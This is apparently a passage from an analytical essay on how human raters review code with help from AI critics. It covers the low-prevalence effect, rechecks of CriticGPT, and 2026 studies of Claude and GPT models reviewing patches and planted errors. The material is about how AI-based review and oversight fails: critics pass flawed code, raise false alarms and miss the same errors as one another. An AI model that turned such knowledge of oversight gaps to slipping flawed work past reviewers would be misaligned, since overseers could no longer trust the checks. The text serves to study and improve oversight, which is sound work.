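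Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and several laboratories have replicated it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers watching for road hazards.

The best-known objection is that people see the rare targets but press the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 people look for tools among toys, fruit and other objects, and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer.

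| Images that contained a tool | Missed, without corrections | Missed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When corrections were allowed, the differences between the three rates were no longer significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had got into the habit of answering "no target" and responded too fast to stop themselves. They pointed out that radiologists take much longer over each image, and cited a large radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence.

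If this were the whole explanation, the effect would hardly matter for code, because participants in these experiments answered in under three seconds on average, while the CriticGPT contractors took around fifty minutes and could edit their critique until they submitted it. But other explanations could apply to code. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Raters who seldom find a bug may likewise stop reading sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention. Such lapses seem at least as likely in an hour of reading code.

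When clear examples of a target become rare, people also tend to widen their idea of what counts as one. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts this tendency with missing rare targets. Whether a clumsy loop counts as a bug is open to disagreement, unlike whether a picture contains a hammer. Raters who see mostly sound code might therefore miss some real bugs and also count some nitpicks as bugs. A critic that raises nitpicks would make the second error easier to commit.

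No experiment on code review seems to have varied the share of flawed code and measured how many flaws people miss. An observational study of the Chromium OS project, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch defects when they took longer and when the change was a bug fix, and less likely when the change touched many directories. A bug fix might make reviewers more alert, but it also differs from other changes in many other ways, so this comparison can't replace an experiment.

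Raters will probably miss more flaws when flaws are rare, at least if the flaws are clear-cut, but the effect may not be the same size for code as for images. Most of the increase in misses in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment also came when targets were much rarer than the wrong patches that Shen and colleagues counted.

A particular kind of bug can be very rare even when bugs in general are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rater who finds a bug in every other answer might still see a symbolic-link flaw only twice a year, and so get almost no practice at finding it.

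Companies could mix known bugs into ordinary work to keep raters alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that adding trials with known targets and feedback reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often those trials contained the same kind of target. If the same holds for code, planting indexing errors would do little to help raters catch security holes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier attempt with bursts of frequent targets also raised false alarms. Companies should therefore vary the known bugs and include sound code, so that raters can learn when they have flagged a problem that isn't there.

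### Answers that a first rater called flawless

McAleese and colleagues came closest to testing a critic on mostly sound material when they rechecked "flawless" answers. Reviewers marked down 24% of the answers that the critic had faulted, and second raters without critiques marked down 6%.

The fourfold difference doesn't show how many additional flaws the critic revealed, because the paper doesn't report what share of the "flawless" answers the critic faulted. If it faulted a quarter of them, then 24% of that quarter is 6% of the total, the same share that second raters found without a critic, and the critic would have added nothing to a second reading. If it faulted half of them, the share marked down would be 12% of the total, twice what second raters found without a critic.

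Reviewers may also have deferred to the critic when it was wrong, and without an answer key it is uncertain how often they did. Suppose the critic faulted 100 answers. If 24 had serious problems and the reviewers judged every complaint correctly, they would mark down 24. They would also mark down 24 if only ten had serious problems and they accepted those ten complaints plus 14 of the 90 unfounded ones. In the second case, more than half of the lowered ratings would be mistakes, even though the reviewers would have rejected about five out of six unfounded complaints.

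So a rater can resist most false claims and still do harm when flaws are rare. Some of the complaints that left a rating roughly unchanged may also have been true but minor.

A better way to measure the critique's effect on verdicts would be to give two random groups of raters the same answers that the critic had faulted, and show the critique to only one group. To find out how much of the effect was deference, researchers would also need some answers that experts had confirmed were sound, with a plausible but false complaint attached.

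Companies can also choose which answers to recheck. McAleese and colleagues found that starting with the critiques their reward model scored highest turned up more problems and fewer invented ones. This raises the share of flawed answers among those the raters see, so accepting a complaint becomes more reasonable. However, an answer without a complaint never reaches the second rater, so if the critic misses a flaw, the "flawless" rating stays in the training data.

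### What AI reviewers get wrong in 2026

Critics have improved since these experiments. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and the small Haiku) review 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering. The models could see the original request, run the code and write their own tests.

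The researchers' final labels classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. The wrong patches were deliberately hard cases. Nearly all of them passed the benchmark's ordinary tests but failed stricter ones. The reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches but rejected only 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and setting. Opus at high effort did best overall, accepting 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejecting two of the 35 correct ones.

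Substituting Opus's rates for those of the illustrative critic gives these approximate numbers of errors per 100 answers:

| Flawed answers in the batch | Critic | Sound answers flagged | Flawed answers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Illustrative | 27 | 2 |
| 10 | Opus 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90 | Illustrative | 3 | 18 |
| 90 | Opus 5.5 | 1 | 41 |

McAleese and colleagues did not report CriticGPT's false alarm rate on sound code, so the illustrative critic is not a measurement of CriticGPT. They did say that the rate of invented bugs in its critiques was "still quite high". Raters regularly have to reject false claims from a critic of that kind, but seldom from one like Opus, whose flags would be right about half the time in the mostly sound batch. The main danger with a critic like Opus is the flawed code that it passes.

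The false alarms also differed in kind. Across all models and settings, only one of the 27 rejections of correct patches made a main claim that was clearly untrue. In 18 cases the reviewer described a real defect that the project's official fix also had, and in five it described a real defect outside the scope of the request. Two claims could not be settled. Language models did this classification, and no person checked it. If it is roughly right, a rater who sees such a complaint mostly has to decide whether the defect should count against the answer, rather than whether it exists.

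Evidence in the complaints makes them easier to check. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a specific input with its result or a command that the reviewer had run. A rater can repeat such a test in a minute, which makes it much more useful than a vague warning about vulnerabilities.

When a critic misses a flaw, the rater gets no demonstration of it. At low effort, Opus passed 18 patches with no recorded reasoning, six of them wrongly. A rater who sees only the verdict can't tell these passes from ones that followed a thorough search. An explicit pass may also reassure a rater more than an empty list of comments would.

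A flaw that the critic misses leads to an omission error only if the rater would have caught it without the critic. These patches passed the benchmark's tests, so many raters might miss the flaws even when working alone. The risk is greatest for raters with specialist knowledge, who could have found the flaws themselves but have learned to trust the critic's verdicts because its complaints are usually sound.

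Part of the problem may be easy to fix. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. If a company shows raters the full review instead of only the verdict, they can disagree with the verdict in those cases without having to find the defect themselves.

The miss rates call for some caution because the labels are disputable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting them may have been correct. The reviewers still accepted 35% to 74% of the other 23. Another reason for caution is that Shen and Zhang work for a company that makes an AI review tool, although their results do not encourage relying on one.

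The low false alarm rate depends partly on the instructions. Shen and colleagues told the reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Critics that write comments instead of verdicts may still produce many doubtful ones. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, each code change contained one known bug. Claude Opus 5 found many more of these bugs than Claude Opus 4.6, but it also gave readers about six findings per change to check, compared with about two. Nobody checked whether the findings other than the known bugs were real. A false comment among several good ones may be harder to notice than it was in 2024, even if false comments are now rarer.

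### Asking a different model for a second review

If one critic misses too much, a company can add a second. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether the second critic should be a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each piece. One reviewer was Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session, without the conversation that had produced the text. The others were GPT-5.4 and two older Gemini models.

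Claude and GPT-5.4, reviewing once each, together found 56.7% of the 150 planted errors, while Claude reviewing twice found 42.7%. This suggests that the two models find different errors, but the mixed pair may have done better only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in one review, as many as Claude found in two. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4 (a difference of 4.1 percentage points, 95% interval −2.1 to 10.3).

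On code alone, Claude's single reviews had the best balance between errors found and unconfirmed complaints. GPT-5.4, when it also had the original request, found slightly more of the planted errors in code (40% against 37%), but a smaller share of its complaints matched a planted error (36% against 47%). The unmatched complaints were not necessarily false, since the code may have had other defects.

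Different models can also make new kinds of false claim. Song's automatic classification attributed 9% of the other models' unmatched complaints to gaps in those models' knowledge. In most of these, the model wrongly claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. A rater can look this up, but one who doesn't know the tool may find the complaint convincing, much like the false comment about PyCryptodome's name.

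The evidence for choosing a different model is weak. Song is the only author, all the material was in Korean, and a program matched complaints to planted errors without anyone checking the matches by hand. Song couldn't verify the records of Claude's reviews against the model's original output. Claude also found anywhere from 29 to 56 errors depending on the run, and the main comparison used its best run.

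In the main comparison, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that Claude also missed. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. Because the two critics tend to miss the same errors, a rater has less reason to trust the code than it seems when neither finds a problem.

A company with two critics also has to decide whether to show raters every complaint or only those that both critics make. When most answers are sound, requiring agreement could spare raters many false claims. But of the 85 planted errors that Claude or GPT-5.4 found, only 35 appeared in both reviews. Requiring agreement would have left raters to find the other 50 on their own.
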